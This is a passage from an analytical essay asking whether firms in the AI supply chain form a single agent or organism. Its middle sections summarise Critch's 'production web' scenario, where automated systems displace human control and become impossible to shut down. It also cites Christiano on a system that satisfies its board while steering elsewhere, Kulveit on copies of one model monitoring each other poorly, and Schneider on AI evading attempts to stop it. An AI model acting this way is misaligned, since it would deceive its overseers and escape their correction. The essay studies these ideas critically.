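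Their measures come from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of a variable, H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), is the uncertainty about its value in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between two variables, I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R|S), is the amount by which knowing S reduces the uncertainty about R. If Sₙ is the state of a system at step n and Eₙ is the state of its environment, the paper defines three quantities:

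- Organismal individuality, A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next state.
- Colonial individuality, A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), is how much the system's present state reveals to someone who already knows the state of the environment.
- Environmental determination, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), is how much the environment reveals to someone who already knows the state of the system.

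Suppose a datacentre is busy half the time and quiet the other half, and has a 0.9 probability of staying in the same state from one month to the next. An observer who doesn't know this month's state has 1 bit of uncertainty about next month's. Knowing it reduces that uncertainty to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. A* is the difference, so the datacentre carries about 0.53 bits of information from each month to the next.

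This number doesn't show where the persistence comes from. The table compares that datacentre with two others that are also busy half the time.

| What determines the datacentre's next state | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its own state with probability 0.9, whatever happens outside | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| It copies its customer's state a month late, and the customer keeps its own state with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
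| It keeps its state if a coin tossed outside lands heads, and switches if it lands tails | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The datacentre that copies its customer is just as predictable from its own past as the independent one. But its past adds no information once we know what the customer is doing, so its A is zero. A supplier that passively follows one buyer's orders would have the same profile. The next state of the datacentre that depends on the coin can't be predicted from its current state or the coin alone, but the two together determine it. Krakauer and colleagues associate a high A with aggregates such as microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings. But a simple switch can also have an A of one bit, so a high A is weak evidence of anything lifelike.

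A* and A also never fall as a system grows, and the 2020 version of the paper concludes that they can't locate precise boundaries without a penalty for size. For example, two unconnected datacentres on different continents each carry 0.53 bits forward, and together carry 1.06 when counted as one system. An earlier version, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), had suggested finding boundaries by adding variables to a system until this no longer improved how well its present state predicted its future.

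In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) adjusted the score for group size. Dividing by the number of members would give the two unconnected datacentres 0.53 bits each, whether or not we group them. They simulated an ecosystem in which species multiply, mutate and affect one another's survival, with 10,000 runs of 100,000 generations at each of several mutation rates. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had higher adjusted scores than single species. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations remained. By analogy, a supply chain might be a more distinct unit if the same firms trade with each other for decades than if buyers change suppliers every year, but a model of species is weak evidence for that.

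To measure a real supply chain this way, researchers would need orders, stocks, output and staffing for every firm, recorded at the same regular intervals. They would also need many records, because ten measurements with two possible values each have 1,024 joint states and more than a million possible transitions between them. Ten years of monthly records contain only 119 transitions. The result also depends on the interval chosen. The datacentre that carries 0.53 bits from one month to the next carries only about 0.003 bits from one year to the next.

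Applications so far have been to systems quite unlike firms or supply chains. Krakauer and colleagues worked through an example with two interacting binary units, Rajpal and colleagues used simulated species, and *Community First Theory* applied informational measures to communities of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Krakauer and colleagues expect that their approach might reveal new individuals at the scale of societies, but they don't test it on a firm or a supply chain.

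Even unlimited records of a system's behaviour might not be enough to determine where an agent begins and ends. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update according to a fixed rule, to prove that two systems can have identical histories but contain different individuals. Exact copies of an object also can't be told apart by measuring their contents, which are the same. Doubrovinski's solution is to disturb one copy and see where the disturbance goes. For example, if an engineer cuts the power to one of two identical datacentres, they are separate if the other carries on as before, but if it takes over the lost traffic, the disturbance has reached it. The formal version requires knowing how a system would respond to at least three quarters of all possible disturbances, which is feasible for a small grid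 but not for a company.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, in the sense that once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. Suppose the datacentre operator interacts with the rest of the world only through orders, deliveries, payments and network traffic. Someone who knew everything about these would learn nothing more about the operator's internal state by inspecting the chip factory.

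The Markov blanket started as a technical tool in Bayesian inference and became central to the free-energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, adaptive systems persist by staying within a small set of possible states, and a Markov blanket separates each system from its environment. If companies had Markov blankets, we might be able to find their boundaries from data.

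Nearly anything in a statistical model has a Markov blanket. For any variable, the set of all the other variables is one, and smaller blankets are common. The complex can be simplified to a row of five members, each affecting only its neighbours: a machine maker, the chip factory, the datacentre operator, an AI developer and a user. The factory's blanket is the machine maker and the operator. The factory and the operator together have a blanket made up of the machine maker and the developer. Including single members, the row has fourteen unbroken stretches shorter than the whole, and each has a blanket. Having a blanket therefore can't be what makes the factory a unit, let alone an agent.

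*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) argues that the literature conflates two concepts. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are tools in a researcher's model. They have empirical support but can settle few philosophical questions. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They could settle such questions, but only with strong theoretical assumptions. The fourteen blankets in the row of five are Pearl blankets, because they follow from the decision to model each party as a single variable connected only to its neighbours.

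Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the two interpretations lie on a continuum. One could apply this idea to the complex by checking how well a blanket holds up when the model changes. We have more reason to think a boundary around the operator is real if it appears in many different models of the trade than if it disappears when we add a variable. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket is suited to settling whether a mind extends beyond the body.

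For a real firm, a researcher would need data on everything that crosses the proposed boundary, and would then have to check that the inside and outside are otherwise independent. Firms have many connections that their accounts don't record. Engineers at the operator and the factory may be former colleagues who still talk, and both firms may borrow at interest rates that move together. The researcher could add these connections to the blanket or accept an approximate blanket. The philosophical dispute is mainly about minds and cognition and provides no such measurements for firms.

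### The choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. Speed is relative in this sense, since a passenger can be still relative to a train and moving fast relative to the track. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue on philosophical rather than experimental grounds that each property described as essential to it in two earlier accounts depends on the frame.

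Kenton and colleagues found this dependence in their own method, which labels a variable a decision or a goal depending on which other variables the model contains. If we leave out profit, capacity will look like the operator's goal. If we leave out the operator's orders, the factory's output will look like a decision, because it changes with the value of computing and nothing else in the model accounts for the change. The factory then passes the test it failed earlier, even though only the model has changed.

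Other people can check the result once an observer has specified the variables, the boundary and the period, so agency isn't a matter of taste. Some frames are also better than others. The model that leaves out the operator's orders wrongly predicts that the factory would keep adjusting its output if someone froze those orders. List would also ask what inside the factory forms its goals.

It is harder to count agents when two frames predict equally well but give different counts, as with the actor and the critic. If a detailed model of two trading firms and a coarse model of the pair both predict how computing capacity will respond to prices, we can't tell from that evidence whether there are two agents or one. A regulator could use either model to predict how the pair will respond to a tax on computing, but would need the detailed one to predict which firm will try to avoid the tax.

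### A grove with one root

Boundaries are also unclear for the AI models that run inside the complex. *The Pando Problem*, an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, compares them with Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that grow from a single root system. Each tree seems to be an individual, because cutting one down leaves the rest standing. But the grove also seems to be a single organism. We rarely face this choice with a human being, whose body, mind and motives normally go together. Kulveit identifies several things that "the AI" could refer to:

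- a single conversation, in which a particular personality takes shape;
- a trained model, with all the conversations that run on it;
- a family of models that developers keep updating under the same name;
- a character, which developers could probably recreate in a different model by training it on enough examples;
- today's leading AI systems taken together, loosely coordinated by similar training and data.

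Kulveit offers these as aids to intuition and gives no test for choosing among them. The case for treating all the leading systems as one agent is the most speculative. Kulveit compares them with European colonists, who transformed continents without a shared plan. Their example shows that people with similar beliefs and incentives can have a huge combined effect, but not that they form an agent.

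The choice of boundary still matters for AI safety. Some proposals set AI systems against each other, for example by having one look for faults in another's work. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fight. A real contest is hard because the person controlling both hands knows too much about what each will do. Two copies of the same model might be similarly poor opponents, so counting them as independent could make a safety plan seem more protective than it is.

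Doubrovinski's idea of tracing disturbances helps with some of the candidates. If a user types a different question in one conversation, the others normally don't change, just as the other aspens stay standing when one falls. If the developer alters the trained model, every conversation that runs on it can change, just as damage to the root would harm every tree.

The causal test gives different answers for different kinds of change. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained system is generally not an agent if only retraining would change its behaviour, but that the training process is. Today's chatbots can adapt to some changes without retraining. If a user explains that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, the chatbot may stop using it, so a chatbot within a single conversation can pass the test for changes that someone can describe to it. For changes that require retraining,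 the system that adapts also includes the engineers who retrain the model, the data workers who rank its answers and the datacentre that runs the training, so the boundary takes in a large part of the complex.

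## Whether firms linked by trade act as one agent

The causal test can draw one boundary around several firms, but to be an agent, the group would still need some way of forming beliefs and goals. Firms in a supply chain have only their contracts with one another, without the board and rules that a company has for this purpose.

Suppose an AI developer expects demand for computing to double next year, its datacentre operator expects growth of 50 per cent, and the chip factory expects 20 per cent. If they were departments of one company, the company would have to settle on a figure before setting a budget. As separate firms, they can keep disagreeing and each invest according to its own forecast. The voting puzzle doesn't arise because they never vote, but this also means the chain has no forecast of its own, only those of its three members.

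The firms also lack a common way to settle conflicts. If the operator and the factory disagree over a late delivery, they can renegotiate, find other partners or go to court. A judge would decide what the contract requires of each firm, whereas a chief executive in charge of both would consider what was best for the whole business.

Mistakes can persist because no one is responsible for the chain as a whole. For example, ten operators might each need 100 chips during a shortage but order 150, expecting the factory to deliver only two-thirds of any order. The factory then expands to make 1,500 chips, although its customers need only 1,000. If one company owned the operators and the factory, its departments might still exaggerate their needs, but its head could correct the mistake early by demanding honest figures and disciplining anyone who inflated them. In the market, the correction comes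 when the operators cancel their surplus orders and the factory loses money.

### Orders and prices

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy whatever they need on a market. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts. A firm avoids some of these costs by letting a manager direct the work. An employee moves to another department because her manager tells her to, not because that department has offered a better price. For Coase, a firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as making it on the market.

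A manager's authority ends at the boundary of the firm, which is a reason to place the boundary of an agent there. That boundary can move, depending on which work the firm does itself. Google designs its own accelerators, so its managers can order a change to a chip, whereas a developer that buys from Nvidia has to persuade Nvidia to make the change or find another designer.

Prices can coordinate firms that take no orders from each other. Friedrich Hayek illustrated this in 1945 with the example of tin. If a tin mine closes, the price rises and manufacturers around the world use less tin, although most never learn why it became scarce. Tin is one of the minerals in Nvidia's supply chain, so a closure in one country could change how engineers in another design a circuit board. Hayek thought the people involved act as one market because each sees a small part of the situation and these parts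 overlap.

A price carries information about the world through the chain, which is something like the first of List's conditions for agency. But it doesn't give the firms a common goal. When tin becomes expensive, one firm may look for a substitute, another may pay more and a third may give up the product, each doing what suits its own business.

Firms sometimes use prices internally and give orders to other firms. Large companies charge their own departments for services, and a powerful customer can tell a small supplier which machines to use and send inspectors to check. A supplier that sells everything to one such customer is close to being one of its departments, and the two firms might reasonably count as a single agent pursuing the customer's goals. No customer has that kind of power over the complex as a whole. TSMC, Nvidia and ASML each have something the others can't easily replace,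 and none can command the rest.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Some patterns of behaviour persist without a commander or a shared way of making decisions. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People at the front choose the route and people at the back follow, but the lead may change along the way. The process is "robust" because it continues despite disturbances to its members, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't much matter which member does what.

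Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one member out of going along. He suspects that some dangerous developments in AI are similar. Shutting down one company might not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all companies face.

The walk is a slightly misleading example of agency because everyone in the group wants to reach the restaurant. Critch's other cases don't require a shared aim. In one, two hostile countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation, and a faulty warning system starts a war that kills everyone. It makes little difference whether a computer launches the attack or a person does after reading the computer's false alarm. The two countries are parts of one robust process even though each is trying to defeat the other, so robustness alone can't show that the participants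 form an agent.

### The production web

Critch's main example is an imagined future economy that he calls the "production web". It begins when technology companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do most of their work, including resolving conflicts among staff. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so almost every industry adopts the software.

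The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. Together they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing, so they can eventually operate without supplies from anyone else. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous payments.

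Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down. Production then uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

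Critch tells the story four times and changes who does what:

| Version | Work that companies automate first | What happens around them |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies abandon human-run banks for digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on |
| 1b | Software engineering | Much the same as in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate and regulators demand more reports, but countries with loose rules grow faster, and strict ones relax theirs or fall behind |
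| 1d | Bargaining between businesses | Automated organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days, and governments react slowly because the results look good |

All four versions end in human extinction, and Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop. A company that waits for human approval closes deals more slowly, loses customers, and then either automates or shrinks. This happens whether the people causing the delay are managers, engineers or bankers. Observers who know about the loop can therefore predict that automation will spread, even if they don't know where it will start.

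Critch compares two explanations of the disaster. In the first, many agents each contributed to it and none was the main cause. In the second, competition to produce more gradually excluded humans from control. He regards both as correct, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. But the first suggests giving every AI system and company a strong preference against displacing people, while the second suggests reducing competitive pressure or creating more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He thinks both remedies are probably necessary. Some robust processes could also help, and he endorses a proposal for organisations to compete at finding better ways to regulate AI.

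The stories are thought experiments, not data-based forecasts. But they show that a supply chain could keep moving in one direction, and resist attempts to stop it, even if nothing chose that direction.

### An agent made of parts of agents

Critch offers an informal definition for readers who would rather call such a process an agent. The process's boundary, by which he means the line between an agent and its surroundings, must cut across the boundaries of the "host agents" on which it runs, and the process must tend to keep functioning if someone interferes with one of those hosts. Competition in the AI industry seems to meet both conditions. It involves many firms' pricing and purchasing decisions but not everything those firms do, and it would continue if one of them closed.

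The definition is permissive because it doesn't mention beliefs or goals. A traffic jam on a motorway also meets it. The jam depends on how drivers brake and accelerate but not on where they are going, and it persists when any one of them takes an exit. But the jam doesn't represent the road or aim to keep drivers waiting.

Critch doesn't recommend the definition. He thinks treating these processes as agents would cause more confusion than it is worth, and he warns against thinking of them as people. He wants to draw attention to control loops that we miss when we look only at individuals, companies and governments, as we usually do. He also cites Turchin and Denkenberger, who describe an economy of companies without humans as a product of market forces rather than an agent.

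The apparent goal of competition depends on what customers, investors and governments reward. If customers began to prefer companies with human managers, the same competitive pressure would push companies to rehire people. A defender of agency could reply that competition has the goal of more production, since it corrects departures from that goal as a thermostat corrects the temperature. But competition has no equivalent of the thermostat's setting, which someone can read and change.

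### Would well-behaved companies build the production web?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected in the discussion of Critch's post that companies working for their shareholders wouldn't behave like this. Such a company might produce a great deal and reinvest nearly all its earnings to stay competitive, but only as a means to an end, and its shareholders could still decide how to use the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, a management system that served them would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories, and it would have strong reason to warn the board beforehand. In Christiano's view, the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that individual systems fail to do what their owners want.

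He also argued that competition rewards companies that produce but doesn't require them to value production for its own sake. If something in the web does value it that way, he thought, it is either one of the automated systems, because its owners failed to give it the right goals, or a new agent distributed across several companies, but Critch hadn't described such an agent or explained how it would arise.

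Critch replied that serving one's owners is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the system's course. Other companies skip these meetings and act faster, so the board tells its own system to consult it less, even though the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach. Small imperfections also matter over many decisions. A system with an independent 0.9999 probability of serving its owners in each decision would have almost no chance of serving them in all of a million decisions.

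Christiano objected that a system that keeps its board satisfied while leading the company in a direction the board doesn't want is a standard example of the failure AI safety researchers are trying to prevent. Another participant suggested that the two disagreed about how hard it is to check on such a system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, a board that stops checking has given in to competition, but if it takes nearly as much work as training the system did, the system was badly flawed to begin with.

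A third researcher, Carl Shulman, doubted that bargaining would fail so completely. He argued that a handful of governments have enough power over companies to impose a slowdown, and that competent AI advisers would tell those governments' leaders that they were about to die. Critch thought governments might still compete by giving up control a little at a time.

Critch and Christiano disagree about what would cause the disaster. Critch attributes it to company boards failing to agree to slow down, while Christiano attributes it to software that doesn't obey. Neither explanation requires an agent above the companies. If anything, the boards' failure to agree is evidence against such an agent, because a single agent in charge of all the companies wouldn't have to negotiate with itself before slowing down.

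### Humans as parts of a global brain

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, comes closer to saying that a system spread across many firms could act. Her argument has four premises:

- AI becomes "hyperintelligent". This covers superintelligence, but also "savant" systems like today's chatbots, which surpass humans in some ways and fall well short in others.
- At least one hyperintelligent AI is a global brain: an integrated system with a worldwide presence on the internet, which adapts as it goes and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
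- People become nodes in this system, which means that they supply it with information and receive feedback from it.
- If these three things happen, the people connected in this way are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that connected humans become part of a global brain. Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true. She finds the second hard to judge because such a system could have hidden abilities, but she expects that premise to become true within five to ten years if nothing unforeseen happens.

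People can be nodes without brain implants. A camera that streams pictures of a beach is a one-way node because it receives nothing in return. Someone scrolling through a social media feed is a "dynamical" node because the platform learns from what she watches and uses that information to choose what she sees next. Schneider doesn't claim that the resulting system is conscious or that it includes the whole internet.

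Schneider's argument establishes less about agency than the phrase "global brain" suggests, because her definition covers two kinds. An autonomous global brain makes decisions and pursues its own goals, while a "leashed in" one is under an organisation's control. Her conclusion would be true even if every global brain were leashed in, and people would then be parts of a company's tool. Schneider also uses "agential" in a thin sense borrowed from AI safety and cybersecurity. A system is agential in this sense if it can act independently, for example by attacking a network or evading human attempts to stop it, whether or not it has beliefs and desires.

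Her global brain also differs from the supply chain behind a chatbot. A node in the global brain has to compute something or supply sensory information, so datacentres and users qualify. Making the chips or powering them isn't enough for a factory or power station to qualify. The global brain therefore includes huge numbers of users who aren't part of the supply chain and excludes much of the industry that is.

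Schneider usefully distinguishes systems that belong to one company from systems that cross company lines. Gmail, Google Docs and Google's search engine share data and models, and the same management sets their goals. When AI services from rival companies interact, they can form what she calls a hybrid megasystem, over which no single company or government has authority. She compares developers' safety tests of their own products to explaining how a flock moves by studying one bird. Even experts may be unable to say where such a system ends, because one app can be part of several networks.

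She worries that these systems could form alliances and hostile factions and acquire goals that nobody gave them. She cites an experiment in which OpenAI had two teams of AI players compete at hide-and-seek, and the players learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage. This shows that interacting AI systems can find methods their designers didn't expect. It is weak evidence that a combined system can acquire new goals of its own, since the players were still trying to win at hide-and-seek and the two teams never merged.

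Another of her ideas suggests a practical way to look for unity. When parts combine into a larger system, they often lose some of the freedom they had separately, an effect known as "dissolvence". For example, a cell in an animal's body can do less by itself than a free-living cell. If firms were merging into one agent, we would expect them to lose the ability to leave or to choose a different policy from their partners.

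### Investors who are also customers

AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* traces many of the ties between AI firms to the need for computing power. Developers need more and more of it to train larger models and answer users' requests, so OpenAI and Anthropic formed partnerships with cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

Some partners then became each other's investors and customers. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia chips. If Anthropic does well, the other two gain both as shareholders and as suppliers. Microsoft has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

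These deals give the firms a reason to plan together. A large advance commitment lets the cloud company build datacentres that it might otherwise consider too risky. But owning a small share of another firm does little to change a company's incentives. In the earlier example, a redesign would cost the chip factory 5 million dollars and earn the datacentre operator 8 million. If the factory owned 11 per cent of the operator, the share that ASML holds in Mistral AI, its part of the gain would be 0.88 million dollars. It would still refuse to pay for the redesign unless the operator compensated it. The factory would need to own more than 62.5 per cent to profit from the redesign without compensation, and a stake that large would normally give it control of the operator.

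Microsoft's position also shows why a web of investments differs from a merger. A company that backs two competitors can profit whichever wins. It doesn't need them to share a plan, and it may prefer that they keep competing for its computing power.

Rivals also trade directly. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), the start-up Reflection agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, 150 million dollars a month to use chips in its Colossus 2 datacentre. SpaceXAI also develops AI models, and it has similar agreements with Anthropic and Google. The payments run from July 2026 through 2029 and would total 6.3 billion dollars. But after the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so each is firmly bound for only about half a year and has given up very little freedom.

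### The dispute over Cursor

A 2026 dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX shows how linked firms can act when their interests diverge. Cursor is a coding tool that uses AI models from several developers. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August for 60 billion dollars, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day.

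OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI was also about to release a more capable model, Astra, and wanted to be sure that customers used it properly. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted, but said it would provide no new models during that period.

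OpenAI and Anthropic responded in opposite ways to Cursor's change of ownership. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic, by contrast, will keep adding computing power to support its Claude models in Cursor, according to Tom Brown, one of its founders. These decisions make sense given each company's history with Musk and its commercial position, but they would be much harder to explain as the policy of a single agent that included both companies.

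The dispute also fit Critch's account in some respects. The supply of AI models to programmers was robust in his sense, because it could have continued by other routes after one supplier withdrew. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of the tool's traffic, so programmers had plenty of alternatives. According to International Business Times Australia, they could also still have reached OpenAI's models through Cursor, using their own OpenAI accounts or the cloud services of Microsoft or Amazon.

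OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting off access, and in early December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, would get OpenAI's newest models, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections governing the use of its models and their output.

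OpenAI first used its right to leave its arrangement with SpaceX, then agreed to stay once it had better protection against its own customer. A department in a company can't normally do either, because an executive above it can order it to keep cooperating, but SpaceX and OpenAI have no shared superior. Someone who recorded only whether programmers could use OpenAI's existing models in Cursor would probably have seen no interruption, and might have taken the two companies for parts of one stable system. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX also had to pay OpenAI to stay.

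## Whether the complex maintains itself as an organism does

A supply chain might resemble an organism even if it isn't a single agent. A tree has no beliefs or plans, but for decades it grows new leaves, seals its wounds and draws energy from sunlight. The AI complex also keeps running as its chips fail and its staff leave. How closely this resembles life depends on how much of the renewal the complex does itself, and on what makes something an organism.

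### The work of upkeep

A datacentre's most urgent need is power. If the grid fails, batteries typically keep it running until its generators start. Cooling comes next, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Sensors measure the temperature, a control program changes the speed of fans and pumps, and technicians repair the equipment when it wears out.

Chip failures are less sudden but happen all the time. If a datacentre has 20,000 accelerators and one in twenty fails each year, that makes 1,000 failures a year, or nearly three a day. Monitoring software detects the errors and moves the work to a machine the operator keeps idle for this purpose. A technician swaps the failed chip for a spare, and the operator orders more. The machines in the factory that makes the spares also need cleaning and new parts.

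Software doesn't wear out, but it can stop working properly when the hardware changes, an attacker finds a weakness or an update contains a mistake. Engineers trace the fault, go back to an earlier version if they have to, then write and test a repair. Staff need replacing too. If the operator has 200 technicians and a fifth leave every year, it has to hire 40 new ones a year and pair them with experienced colleagues until they can work alone.

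| What needs renewing | What the complex does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Generates and delivers electricity | Fuel, wind or sunlight |
| Cooling | Controls and repairs the equipment | Pumps, water and outside air |
| Chips | Designs, makes, tests and installs them | Silicon, minerals, chemicals and suppliers' parts |
| Software | Finds faults and writes repairs | Code that outside programmers wrote |
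| Staff | Recruits, trains and pays them | People whom families, schools and states raised |

A single firm does much less than the middle column suggests. The datacentre operator mainly does repairs, and buys its chips and usually its electricity. The supply chain makes both the chips and the electricity. The industry adds rival developers and factories, so more of the work can continue if one firm fails. But none of the three raises children, and all need money from customers or investors to pay for the rest.

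### Making one's own parts

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-making, in 1972 to describe living cells. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) quotes their definition. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which keep regenerating the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit in space. A cell's metabolism, for example, makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the metabolism needs.

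Systems that produce something other than themselves are "allopoietic". Connor and Defant give the example of a car factory, which makes cars and not more factories. The example is slightly misleading, because a cell only has to keep remaking itself to be autopoietic and doesn't have to make a second cell. The factory is allopoietic because it doesn't make its own presses, robots and walls.

By this standard a datacentre and a chip factory are both allopoietic, since they make products for customers. The supply chain comes closer to producing itself because it uses some of its own products. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain older ones, and chips control the machines that print chips and the power stations that supply those machines. But these loops remake only some of the equipment, and most of what an AI datacentre produces goes to users.

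The boundary is a bigger problem. A datacentre has walls, but outside builders put them up. A firm maintains a legal boundary by hiring and dismissing people and by buying and selling property, but that boundary doesn't enclose a region of space, because the firm's staff may work from home and its servers may stand in another company's building. Supply chains and industries have neither a physical nor a legal boundary.

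### A robot that orders its own parts

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks a machine could be autopoietic while producing far less of itself. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) responds to the neuroscientist Anil Seth and others who doubt that AI can be conscious, because it isn't autopoietic. Schwitzgebel doesn't see why consciousness should require autopoiesis, but he designs an imaginary robot to show that standard AI and engineering could achieve autopoiesis anyway.

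The robot runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so without power it falls apart. When part of its leg breaks, it orders a replacement, scans it for compatibility, disconnects the damaged part and installs the new one. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a new one arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks, and the robot replaces the damaged pieces. It may also have to recognise and reject fake parts that would ruin it.

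An obvious objection is that the robot doesn't make its own parts, because other people ship them to it. Schwitzgebel replies that humans also depend on things their bodies can't make, such as vitamins and some amino acids, and sometimes order them online. The robot could also do a little manufacturing, such as joining three components into a leg. If autopoiesis has to be continuous, the robot could live in an acidic place that constantly eats away its shell, and keep recoating itself with lacquer from a refillable bag.

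The reply works against the view that an autopoietic system must make everything it consists of, but it is less convincing as a comparison between the robot and a body. A person who eats amino acids builds them into proteins, cells and organs, while the robot receives something close to a finished leg. The difference is one of degree, and the definition doesn't specify how much of itself a system has to make.

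A datacentre operator could pass Schwitzgebel's version of the test, since it detects failed machines, orders, checks and installs replacements, and keeps intruders out. He also imagines a group of robots that, much like a firm, has different roles and recruits and ejects members to keep itself going. But he thinks even his desktop computer might arguably pass, because it repels viruses and sometimes gets new hardware by prompting him to install it. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a firm is like an organism.

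### Staff as parts

The comparison with vitamins fits people less well than it fits chips. A body needs only small amounts of vitamins and builds most of its own structure, whereas the complex builds none of the people who do much of its repair work. Suppose an engineer joins the chip factory at 25 and needs a year of training. Her family, schools and the state have already spent 25 years raising and educating her. The firms indirectly help to support the next generation through wages and taxes, but most of those children will work elsewhere.

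If we extended the boundary to include the families and schools, the system would produce its own people. But engineers also need farmers and nurses, who need schools of their own, and there is no obvious place to stop before the system includes a whole society. According to *Human societal development*, some scientists have suggested since the mid-1990s that human society is becoming an individual at a higher level than the person, as groups of cells once became animals. If they are right, the AI industry is at most one organ of a society-wide organism.

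Staff can also outlast the firm they work for, whereas an animal's cells usually die with it. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, observe that an organism's parts typically depend on the whole for their existence, while a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes it apart. If a datacentre operator goes bankrupt, other firms can buy its chips and hire its technicians.

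### Parts that maintain one another

Montévil and Mossio think the theory of autopoiesis never made clear what kind of circle a living system has to form. Their own account, which Mossio also developed with the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, starts with constraints. A constraint is something that channels a process without being used up by it. Blood vessels direct oxygen to the cells and have the same shape after the oxygen has passed. More exactly, C is a constraint on a process that turns A into B, over a time scale τ, if:

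- the process turns out differently under the influence of C than it would without C;
- the features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, over the same time scale τ.

The time scale matters because constraints do wear out eventually. An enzyme is unchanged after speeding up a reaction but decays over a longer period, and the cell has to replace it. To do so, the cell uses messenger RNA, which guides the assembly of the new enzyme and isn't consumed either. The enzyme therefore depends on the messenger RNA, in the sense that one constraint acts on the process that produces or repairs the other. A set of constraints has closure if:

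- each one depends directly on at least one other in the set;
- each one helps, directly or indirectly, to produce or maintain at least one other in the set;
- the set can't be split into two sets that each meet the first two conditions.

Closure is a stronger requirement than a feedback loop. Mossio and Bich (2014) discuss the water cycle in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* Rain feeds rivers and lakes, and water from the lakes forms new clouds. The slope of the ground directs the rivers, but the cycle can exist without having produced that slope. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* makes the same distinction between feedback and closure. Two firms that buy from each other form a feedback loop, but they have closure only if they also maintain the equipment, skills and rules that let them operate.

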